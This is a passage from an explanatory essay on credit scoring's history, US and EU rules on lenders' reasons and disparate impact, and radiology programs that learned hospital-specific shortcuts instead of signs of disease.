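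Making a scorecard was mostly manual work. The records of past loans were handwritten cards in shopping-centre loan offices, so Fair Isaac sent analysts with advanced degrees around the country to photograph them. Staff in California then coded the records for a computer. The clerks who used the finished scorecard had no computer and often no calculator, so Fair Isaac limited it to ten or twelve questions and made addition the only arithmetic.

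Large retailers adopted credit scoring before banks did, because a customer buying a refrigerator on credit would not wait days for an answer and department stores were already computerising their billing. Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store chain, signed its first scoring contract in 1960 and eventually had 26 scorecards for different parts of the country. Banks were warier. Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, quotes an industry representative who told Congress in 1974 that formal scoring would "freeze credit granting criteria into established molds".

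That year Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which banned certain grounds for refusing credit and gave lenders a reason to want decisions they could document. Credit cards gave them another reason to use scoring, since a lender makes no money on a small loan if an officer spends an hour investigating the applicant. By 1981 Sears had about 1,800 scoring models, one for each of two card plans at each of its roughly 900 stores, according to Reichert, Cho and Wagner's *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models*. Mortgages followed in 1995, when Freddie Mac, the federally chartered mortgage company, recommended scoring to the lenders it dealt with.

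### A scorecard worked through

In 1977 Fair Isaac printed an example scorecard in its newsletter, with points typical of those in real use. The table shows five of the scorecard's eight characteristics and two imaginary applicants.

| Characteristic | Points on the card | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | Under 3.5 or no answer: 30; 3.5 to 7.5: 38; 7.5 or more: 42 | 2 years: 30 | 10 years: 42 |
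| Bank account | None: 10; savings: 20; checking: 28; both: 34 | Both: 34 | Checking: 28 |
| Finance company credit | Any: 0; none listed: 22 | None: 22 | One loan: 0 |
| Income (evidently monthly) | Under $600: 30; $600–699: 42; $700–1,199: 47; $1,200 or more, or no answer: 59 | $900: 47 | $650: 42 |
| Bad marks at the credit bureau | None: 16; no rating: 5; one: −13; two or more: −40 | None: 16 | One: −13 |
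| **Total** | | **149** | **99** |

The newsletter gave no cut-off score. If the lender sets one at 115, it accepts the first applicant and refuses the second. No single answer disqualifies the second applicant. Without the finance company loan, he would have scored 121 and got credit despite the bad mark.

Durand's figures show how such points can be derived. Borrowers with ten years or more in their occupation accounted for 45.5% of the good loans and 22.0% of the bad ones, a ratio of 2.07. For those with under three years, the shares were 22.2% and 30.0%, a ratio of 0.74. The first group's odds of repaying are therefore about 2.8 times the second's. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a clerk can add points instead. On a scale where every 20 points double the odds of repayment, ten years in an occupation would earn about 30 points more than under three.

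Statisticians fit the weights for all the characteristics together. Setting each weight separately would count some facts twice, because people who keep the same job for years also tend to keep the same address. Most lenders now use logistic regression, which assumes that log(p/(1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁X₁ + … + wₘXₘ, where p is the applicant's chance of repaying, the Xs represent the answers on the form, and the ws are the weights that best fit the lender's past loans.

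The cut-off score is a business decision. A lender that loses nine times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one should reject applicants below the score at which nine in ten repay. If its managers want to lend less, they can raise the cut-off, and every branch will tighten by the same amount.

Scorecard builders did not have to know why customers of finance companies defaulted more often. Those customers may have been short of money, or banks may have already turned them down. In *Consumer Credit Modelling*, Thomas describes a pragmatic philosophy in which builders considered any information that improved the prediction and did not try to model causes. They also assumed that whatever had predicted default a year or two earlier would still do so.

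### Did scorecards beat loan officers?

Fair Isaac and its customers sold scoring mainly on the claim that it predicted default better than people did. The evidence was largely indirect. James Myers and Edward Forgy published an early study of numerical credit scoring in 1963, and later surveys cite it for the claim that scoring cut defaults by half or more. But a fall in defaults after a lender adopts scoring is hard to interpret, because the lender may also have become stricter or the economy improved.

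Psychologists had better evidence, though it came from other fields. In 1954 Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend on parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in *Science* in 1989, even for cases where the expert had more information than the formula. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies. Depending on how large a difference had to be to count, formulas predicted better in up to half of the studies and people in up to one in seven. The rest were roughly tied. Rona-Tas points out that only five of the 136 concerned economic matters. The formula did better in four of the five, but only marginally in two of those.

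Gary Chandler and John Coffman wrote in 1979 that nobody had reported a study comparing credit scoring with loan officers' judgment. Such a study would have had to run both methods in parallel under controlled conditions. Their article has since become a standard citation for the claim that scoring is superior.

Researchers had records of overrides, where an officer had lent to somebody the scorecard would have refused. These loans tended to go bad, but the officers were choosing among the riskiest applicants, whose loans would default more than average even if the officers chose well. The fair comparison is with loans to people who only just passed the cut-off. The studies also left out overrides in the other direction, where an officer refused somebody the scorecard would have accepted.

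Scorecards were still probably at least as accurate as the officers they replaced. Lending resembles other tasks on which formulas do well, with thousands of similar cases and a few recorded facts about each. Officers also got poor feedback. Their managers looked into loans that went bad but could not tell when an officer had turned away a good customer, which gave officers a reason to be too cautious. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) observes that officers differed in experience and in how they weighed the same facts, so an applicant's chances could depend on which officer handled the application.

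The spread of scoring is weak evidence of its accuracy, because lenders had many other reasons to switch. Scoring was faster and cheaper, and it let head office control distant branches without having to trust their staff. It could also be profitable even when quite inaccurate. Rona-Tas reports that scoring models typically classify between 60% and 80% of borrowers correctly.

Lenders cared about profit, and default was an imperfect measure of it. When Rona-Tas wrote, around two in five American cardholders paid off their balance every month, so they never defaulted but earned the bank no interest. A borrower who defaults near the end of a long loan may already have made the bank a profit. So even from the lender's point of view, the first premise of the equal-results argument, that the measure captures everything that matters, was doubtful.

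Rona-Tas applied three standard statistical methods to the same British loan data. All three classified the same half or so of the borrowers correctly and the same 12% or so incorrectly. For the other 38%, whether the result was right depended on the method. Two of the methods were equally accurate overall but were right about different people. A bank has little reason to prefer one of these two to the other, but the choice decides whether some applicants get a loan.

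### The applicants nobody lent to

The second premise is that future cases will resemble the test cases. But lenders test a scorecard on people already approved for loans, then use it to score everyone who applies.

Suppose 100 homeowners and 100 renters apply for loans. The officer lends to all the homeowners, and 10 default. The officer lends to only the 20 renters who made a good impression at the interview, and 2 default. The records show a default rate of 10% in both groups, so a scorecard built from them would give no points for owning a home.

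Whether this is a good scorecard depends on how many of the 80 refused renters would have defaulted. If 8 would have, the officer was turning away good customers for no reason, and the scorecard corrects the mistake. If 38 would have, the interviews were screening out risky borrowers, and a lender that now treats renters like homeowners will see 40 of every 100 renters default. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so a larger sample of past loans would not show which is true.

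Durand warned in 1941 that when a factor seemed not to matter among loans that officers had already approved, lenders had no reason to give it more weight, but they also could not assume it was safe to give it less.

Around 1970, Fair Isaac worked with Household Finance, whose application form had a box for marking applicants as black or Spanish. A Household executive said he felt that a black man would not repay as well as a white man in the same circumstances. Isaac proposed to look at the data. His team built one scorecard with race and one without, the results were identical, and Household's management gave in. Isaac was right to ask for evidence, but the data came only from people Household had accepted, as Poon notes, and its officers may have demanded more of black applicants than of white ones. To find out whether the company had been refusing good customers because of their race,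 Isaac would have needed to know how the refused applicants would have repaid.

Statisticians have tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called *reject inference*. Fair Isaac added such estimates to its real data. But the estimates rest on assumptions about how refused applicants differ from accepted ones, which the lender can't check. Credit bureau records help somewhat, since a person refused by one lender may have borrowed from another, though perhaps on different terms.

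The most direct remedy, suggested by Durand, is to make some experimental loans to people the lender would normally refuse. Rona-Tas objects that the results would still mislead, because different people apply once they know that a lender has stopped screening. That is a serious problem if the lender drops its standards altogether, but much less of one if it quietly accepts a small random share of applicants below the cut-off, since applicants would have no reason to behave differently. Lenders can therefore test the second premise, provided that somebody is willing to pay for the bad loans.

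### Capon's objection

Noel Capon, a professor of marketing at Columbia University, became the best-known academic critic of scoring. His *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978) argued that a point system could be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In 1982 Capon called the method "brute force empiricism". Builders of scoring systems tried every fact on the application form and kept whatever correlated with default, even if it had no explanatory link to repayment.

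On the 1977 scorecard, an applicant who left the income question blank got 59 points, as many as somebody in the highest income band. The second applicant in the table earned $650 a month and scored 99. If he had left the question blank, he would have scored 116 and the lender would have accepted him. Perhaps people who left it blank had tended to be well off, but it is hard to see how leaving it blank could make anyone more likely to repay.

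Fair defended the method at a Senate hearing in the late 1970s. He said the law should let lenders use any fact that improved the prediction, and when a senator asked whether this included race, he said it did. He argued that a trait with a proven statistical link to default was by definition not a stereotype, as long as the scorecard weighed it together with other proven traits. Removing such a trait, in his view, would only lead lenders to make more mistakes, including turning down people who would have repaid.

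The industry's other argument was that officers were worse. A manager from Montgomery Ward told Congress that credit departments had used rules of thumb called "blackballs" to turn away whole categories of people, and that no single characteristic could do that on a scorecard. American Banker's *Managing Credit Risk Means Getting the Right Mix* made a similar point after a store card issuer refused a governor of the Federal Reserve. People found the refusal absurd because they assumed that a well-paid white man with no missed payments must be a good risk. The article argued that the data might show a single mother from a minority to be a better risk, even if she earned a quarter as much and had a couple of late payments. An officer would have turned her down at once.

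The industry was right about the loan officers. They always had a reason for their decisions, but few had tested whether it was true. Durand (1941), in *Appraisal of Results*, found that the data supported only some of what credit executives believed. An officer who distrusts people who change jobs often is also generalising from earlier customers, as a scorecard does, but without counting them. Critics of scoring were therefore misleading when they said, as they often did, that officers judged individuals while scorecards judged categories. But scoring did not keep prejudice out by itself. Household admitted that it had briefly used a trial scorecard that gave different points for different races.

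Capon was right that a correlation nobody can explain is fragile. If lenders don't know why a trait predicts default, they can't tell when it will stop doing so. A senior vice president of Republic Bank of Dallas told Congress he was amazed that the scorecard built for the bank's credit card did not separate good borrowers from bad on another of its credit lines. Applicants can also break a correlation by changing their answers. The points for leaving income blank would be worthless as soon as people found out about them, so Fair Isaac advised its customers to keep the points secret. The remedy is to keep testing the scorecard on new borrowers. An explanation can't replace that testing, because a plausible explanation may be false.

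Testing scores against repayment data cannot resolve the other half of Capon's complaint. The second applicant lost 22 points because other people with finance company loans had defaulted. Even if the points are accurate, he may feel that a lender should judge him on something he has done. He would then be objecting to the fourth premise, that nobody is entitled to anything beyond the right result.

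Later scores met part of the objection by changing what they measured. By 2007 many lenders' scores, especially for credit cards, used only the applicant's record with credit bureaus, such as missed payments and existing debts. It is easy to understand why somebody who has missed payments before might miss them again. In a report that year based on about 300,000 credit records, the Federal Reserve Board found that people with lower scores defaulted more often. It also concluded that scoring had raised the share of applications that lenders approved, but it found no clear evidence that the groups who had borrowed least in the past gained most. Between 1983 and 2004, the differences between groups in their use of credit mostly changed little, and some grew.

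## The reasons lenders owe and the grounds they may not use

In the 1970s, while credit scoring was still spreading, Congress settled what American lenders owe the people they score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 outlawed discrimination by sex and marital status. Many lenders had ignored a young wife's wages, or counted only half of them, because they assumed she would soon have children and stop work. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights to the grounds lenders may not use. It also made lenders give reasons to the people they refused. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011.

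Scoring stayed lawful on three conditions. A lender could not score any of the forbidden characteristics except age. If it scored age, it had to show that its system was statistically sound. It also had to tell refused applicants why it had refused them. None of these conditions required anyone to know why a factor predicted default, so Fair Isaac could keep building scorecards. But William Fair had asked for the freedom to use any fact that improved the prediction, and he did not get it.

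### Forbidden characteristics and the exception for age

The Board's official commentary on the regulation, *Supplement I to Part 202 Official Staff Interpretations* (2003), bars scoring systems from using any forbidden characteristic except age as a variable, even when doing so would make the score more accurate. Congress therefore rejected the fourth premise of the equal-results argument, that nobody has a claim to anything beyond the right result. A refused applicant has a complaint if the lender counted her race, even if she would have defaulted.

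Age was different because lenders could show that it predicted default and because Congress mainly wanted to protect older people. A tested scorecard may award points for age as long as applicants of 62 or over get at least as many as the most favoured age group. A loan officer has less freedom and may consider age only where it bears on another relevant factor, such as whether an applicant will retire before the loan is repaid.

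To earn this freedom, a system has to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets four requirements:

1. The data come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable recent period.
2. The system's purpose is to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts and running costs.
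3. Its builders developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep it predictive.

Revalidation checks the premise that future cases will resemble the test cases. The commentary suggests checking the share of late payers in each band of scores, or whether recent applicants still resemble those used to validate the system. A lender that buys a scorecard built on other lenders' customers must also validate it on its own customers once it has the data. That check would have caught the problem at Republic Bank of Dallas, whose credit card scorecard failed when applied to another of its credit lines. The requirements do less to address applicants the lender turned away.

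### The true reason, even an odd one

US law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to send an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days. Under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must either give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that he has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just say that he failed to reach the qualifying score.

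Under the Federal Reserve Board commentary, the reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually scored and must include every principal reason. They don't need much detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and the Board advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

Under the commentary, lenders must also disclose reasons that seem irrelevant. If an applicant lost points for the age of his car, the lender must give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender meets this requirement by giving its true reasons, even if they are poor ones.

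This is better than letting lenders substitute a more respectable reason, such as low income. The applicant would then try to fix the wrong thing, and nobody outside the company would learn what it was scoring, so legislators wouldn't know what to ban. Still, the protection may seem weak, and it leaves Noel Capon's complaint about unexplained correlations unanswered.

### Working out the reasons from a scorecard

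The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the characteristics on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

The table applies both of them to the applicant who scored 99 on five characteristics of Fair Isaac's 1977 scorecard, where the cut-off was 115. The averages are invented.

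| Characteristic | His points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | 42 | 35 | None | 36 | None |
| Bank account | 28 | 22 | None | 25 | None |
| Finance company credit | 0 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Income | 42 | 43 | 1 | 47 | 5 |
| Bad marks at the credit bureau | −13 | 8 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| **Total** | **99** | **117** | | **128** | |

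His biggest problem is the bad mark when he is compared with people who just passed, but the finance company loan when he is compared with all applicants. The averages can differ this way because people with two or more bad marks lose 40 points and seldom pass, so they lower only the average for all applicants. The choice of comparison hardly matters here, since either notice could list the same three reasons, but with more characteristics it could change which reasons are listed.

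Even so, a clerk can do the whole calculation by subtraction. A finance company loan lowers the score by 22 points whatever else is on the form, so once people agree on what to compare it with, they can agree on how much it contributed.

### When the points no longer add up

Many newer credit models combine hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree applies several tests in turn, so the effect of one result depends on the others.

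Suppose such a model gives a typical successful borrower 180 points, and the lender accepts anyone with at least 150. The model takes off 25 points for a short credit history. It takes off 40 for a recent missed payment together with high card balances, but nothing for either alone. An applicant with all three problems scores 115, and the lender refuses him. Three reasonable methods rank his problems differently:

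| Method | Missed payment | Card balances | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the applicant and remove one problem | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Start with the typical borrower and add one problem | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Average the effect of adding each problem, over every possible order | 20 | 20 | 25 |

The averages in the bottom row are called Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, and lenders and software companies use them widely. The short history ranks first among them. Yet a longer history would have brought this applicant only to 140, while fixing either the missed payment or the card balances would have brought him to 155 and got him the loan. All the figures describe the model correctly, so checking them against the model can't show which ones belong in the notice.

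In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data that included German loan records. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and the data scientists the team interviewed had no principled way to choose between them. Lending models in use may have hundreds of inputs, many of them near-duplicates, such as the total owed on cards and the share of the card limit used. A lender has room for about four reasons, so the choice of method can change what an applicant learns.

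Lenders can avoid much of this by using a simpler model. In 2018 Fair Isaac, by then called FICO, ran a contest to explain predictions about home equity loans. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University entered a model that people could read directly, and it was about as accurate as the opaque ones. The result comes from one dataset, but it suggests that before accepting a model whose reasons are ambiguous, a lender should at least measure how much accuracy it would lose with a simpler one.

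### The bureau's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB explained how it reads the law on complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its credit decisions, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

The second circular, from September 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms. The CFPB (2024) concluded that lenders using AI could not tick a listed reason that did not accurately describe the real one. For example, if a lender cut somebody's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

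CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. But the duties they interpreted come from the Act and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not repeal them. A lender with an opaque model still owes its applicants the actual principal reasons. The bureau's explicit warning that complexity is no excuse is no longer in force, though, and the lender may reasonably expect less enforcement.

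### What an applicant can do with a reason

The Senate committee that proposed the notices in 1976 hoped they would expose discrimination, teach people how to improve their credit, and let them correct mistakes.

A notice helps most in correcting mistakes. Someone who has never missed a payment but is refused for "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, he can get a free copy of his credit report and dispute the entry. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with expert help. About a fifth had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about one in twenty of all the participants moved into a better risk band as a result.

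The notice is weaker as advice on how to improve. The applicant who scored 99 might read "income" and look for overtime. An increase from $650 to $700 a month would raise his score only to 104, and he would need $1,200 a month to pass by raising his income alone, but the notice would include none of these figures.

Lenders have some reason not to disclose their reasons in detail. An applicant who learned that a savings account was worth six points could open one and raise his score without becoming any more likely to repay. The problem is much smaller for a factor such as paying bills on time, because an applicant who starts doing so becomes a better risk. A lender that can't safely publish its reasons in detail may therefore be relying on shortcuts like the savings account.

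An applicant who thinks the lender's reason is accurate but unfair has little recourse. The Act doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider or to let him argue his case to a person. He can sue for unlawful discrimination, but his notice won't show how the lender treated other applicants.

### The effects test

A lender can leave race off its scorecard and give honest reasons, yet still refuse far more black applicants than white ones because of a factor that barely improves its predictions. From 1977 Regulation B covered such cases with the *effects test*, also called disparate impact, under which a neutral lending practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group. The Board took this rule from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a North Carolina power company that required a diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out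 mostly black workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reproduces the old commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under that commentary, a practice that had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but the defence failed if the lender could reasonably have met that need equally well with less disparity.

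That last condition mattered most for scoring. Suppose a lender has two models whose approved borrowers default equally often. One approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants, and the other approves 59% and 50%. The lender may have no financial reason to prefer either, but under the effects test it had a strong reason to use the one with the smaller gap. Such choices do arise, as with the two equally accurate methods in Rona-Tas's comparison.

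Like the equal-results argument, the effects test was based on a scorecard's results, but those results included approval rates by group as well as the default rate. The test therefore conflicted with the argument's first premise, that the default rate captures everything that matters.

### The bureau's case for repeal

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever they could. That November the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. A coalition of 21 state attorneys general urged it to stop, according to Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB's amendments to Regulation B* (2025). On 22 April 2026 the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

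In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues that the statute doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court allowed them under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), relying heavily on a phrase in that law against acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to consequences. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the bureau takes to mean intentional discrimination. The Board had based the effects test entirely on committee reports, which the bureau argues can't supply what the text leaves out. The bureau also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will design policies with race in mind, or drop new policies that would have widened access to credit.

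Critics reply that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" to discuss discriminatory effects in *Griggs*, three years before Congress put those words in the Act. The 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* and said that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Act also makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional, though the bureau answers that intention comes in degrees.

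The most awkward point for the bureau is section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in home loans in words much like the credit Act's, with no phrase about consequences. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that section too. The bureau responds that section 805 also contains an exemption for appraisers, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that the credit Act has nothing similar. That difference is real, but the Court explained its view of section 805(a) so briefly that nobody can be sure how much depended on the exemption.

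Lower courts have not settled the matter either. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis of the credit Act's text, that it allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding.

### Two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the community lending group Rise Economy, and two firms that test lending models for disparities, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the bureau in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, so lenders are already operating under it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

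To show that they have the right to sue, the plaintiffs must first prove that the rule directly interfered with their core activities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Alliance argues that lenders will stop working with it to reduce disparities now that the rule no longer gives them a reason to.

A second case began in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers are challenging the repeal, new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and a narrower ban on discouraging applicants (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

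Borrowers can still bring their own claims under the Act. Since 2024 federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could reject the bureau's view. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, and a lender would probably rely on that protection even if a court later struck the rule down.

### What the remaining rules can catch

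The Act's remaining checks mostly concern how a lender reaches its decision. The lender may not use race as a factor in scoring applicants, or deliberately choose a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. If its scoring system uses age, the lender must validate that system. It must also give the true reasons for its decision.

These checks work better for a scorecard with twelve questions, where anyone can look for a suspicious one, than for a model with hundreds of inputs. Such a model can reconstruct much of the information in an applicant's race from his address, shopping and education, even if nobody intended it and no single input looks improper. Each refused applicant may get an accurate notice that mentions only card balances or length of credit history. A racial disparity appears only when somebody compares approval rates across groups, and the Act no longer gives lenders much reason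 to do that. The National Fair Housing Alliance lists lenders' algorithms among its main worries about the repeal.

The bureau is right that looking for a less discriminatory model means considering race while designing it. But the lender can do this without treating any two applicants differently because of their race, since the finished model applies the same rules to everybody. In the example of the two models, a lender that refused to look would be choosing between them without knowing which was less discriminatory.

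Other laws still fill part of the gap. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. The gap is widest for credit cards, car loans and business loans in states whose laws prohibit only intentional discrimination.

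### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about letting machines decide at all. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

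Credit bureaus long argued that Article 22 did not apply to them, since they only calculated scores and the lenders decided. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

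The SCHUFA ruling established who owes the explanation, and in February 2025 the Court ruled on what it must contain, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

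For the applicant who scored 99, an American lender could give "finance company credit" as its whole explanation. A European scorer might have to explain that he would have passed without the loan, which is much more useful. The applicant could also ask for a person to review the decision. But the American lender has to offer its reasons to everyone it refuses, whether a machine or an officer decided, while Europeans usually have to ask for the logic behind a score. Article 22 also does not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part and the score carries little weight, and the courts will have to decide how much weight brings a decision under the article.

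In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria, about as many as Fair Isaac's first scorecards used. Consumers can look up the points and add them up themselves.

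## Radiology software that learned the wrong signs

The second premise of the equal-results argument is that future cases will resemble the test cases. Hospitals can check this more easily than lenders can, because a hospital that buys software to read X-rays can run it on its own scans and compare the results with its doctors' diagnoses. Since 2018, researchers have checked the premise by moving X-ray programs between hospitals, and they have found that some programs with excellent scores depended on where an image came from.

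### How a hospital's identity can pass for a diagnosis

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no stable link to the disease. On a scan, it is usually a trace of how somebody took the image or treated the patient, so it can stop working at another hospital even though the disease looks the same there. For example, a label in the corner of an X-ray is a shortcut to pneumonia if the hospital that uses that label happens to have sicker patients, but a cloudy patch in the lung is not, because the infection causes the patch.

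Suppose Hospital A and Hospital B each supply 1,000 scans, and the disease is present in 40% of A's scans and 2% of B's. A rule based only on the hospital would label every scan from A diseased and every scan from B healthy.

| | Diseased patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (rule says "diseased") | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B (rule says "healthy") | 20 | 980 |

The rule correctly flags 400 of the 420 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 95%. It correctly clears 980 of the 1,580 healthy ones, a specificity of 62%. Researchers often report a single number, the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The diseased scan comes from A and the healthy one from B 59% of the time. Both come from the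 same hospital, and therefore tie, 39% of the time. The AUC is 0.59 plus half of 0.39, or about 0.79.

Within each hospital, the rule gives every patient the same answer, so its AUC is 0.5. At Hospital B it misses all 20 diseased patients. A bigger test of the same kind would not reveal this, because the AUC across both hospitals would still be 0.79 with a million scans from each.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

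An X-ray image can reveal which hospital it came from, even if the program reading it isn't told. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of Mount Sinai's. On test images from both places, a rule that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on those test images, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in its training.

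This looks like a failure in Indiana. But the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that had supplied its training data. The combined score had overstated its ability everywhere, because much of that score came from ranking Mount Sinai's images above the NIH's. (The Indiana figure is also imprecise, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.)

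The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

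Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians mark left or right with a metal token that differs between hospitals, but the network could also identify an NIH image from most regions of it without the token. Training a program at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency patients from ward patients in over 6,000 images without an error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images themselves.

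### COVID-19 detectors and the left-right marker

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported programs that could detect COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and the rest from another. This was an extreme version of the two-hospital example, with COVID-19 rates of 100% in one collection and zero in the other, so any consistent difference between the collections separated the two groups perfectly.

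DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a program using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 NIH images from before the pandemic. The program did very well on new images from the same collections, but lost half its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Programs trained on the Spanish images did badly on the original collections, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

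To find out what the program was using, researchers swapped the left-right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The marker from the COVID-19 image multiplied the program's estimated odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way.

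These programs probably did little harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used them rarely, if at all, because doctors relied on laboratory tests and hospitals worried about liability. At least one program had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone used it on patients.

### Chest drains and beer

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let out the trapped air. Many of the NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung were taken after this treatment, so the drain is visible. In 2020 the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network on such images and found an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors most need to find the patients without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet. An emergency department using such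 a program might send one of these patients home, as Zech and colleagues had warned. Testing the program at another hospital might not expose the fault, since hospitals everywhere use drains.

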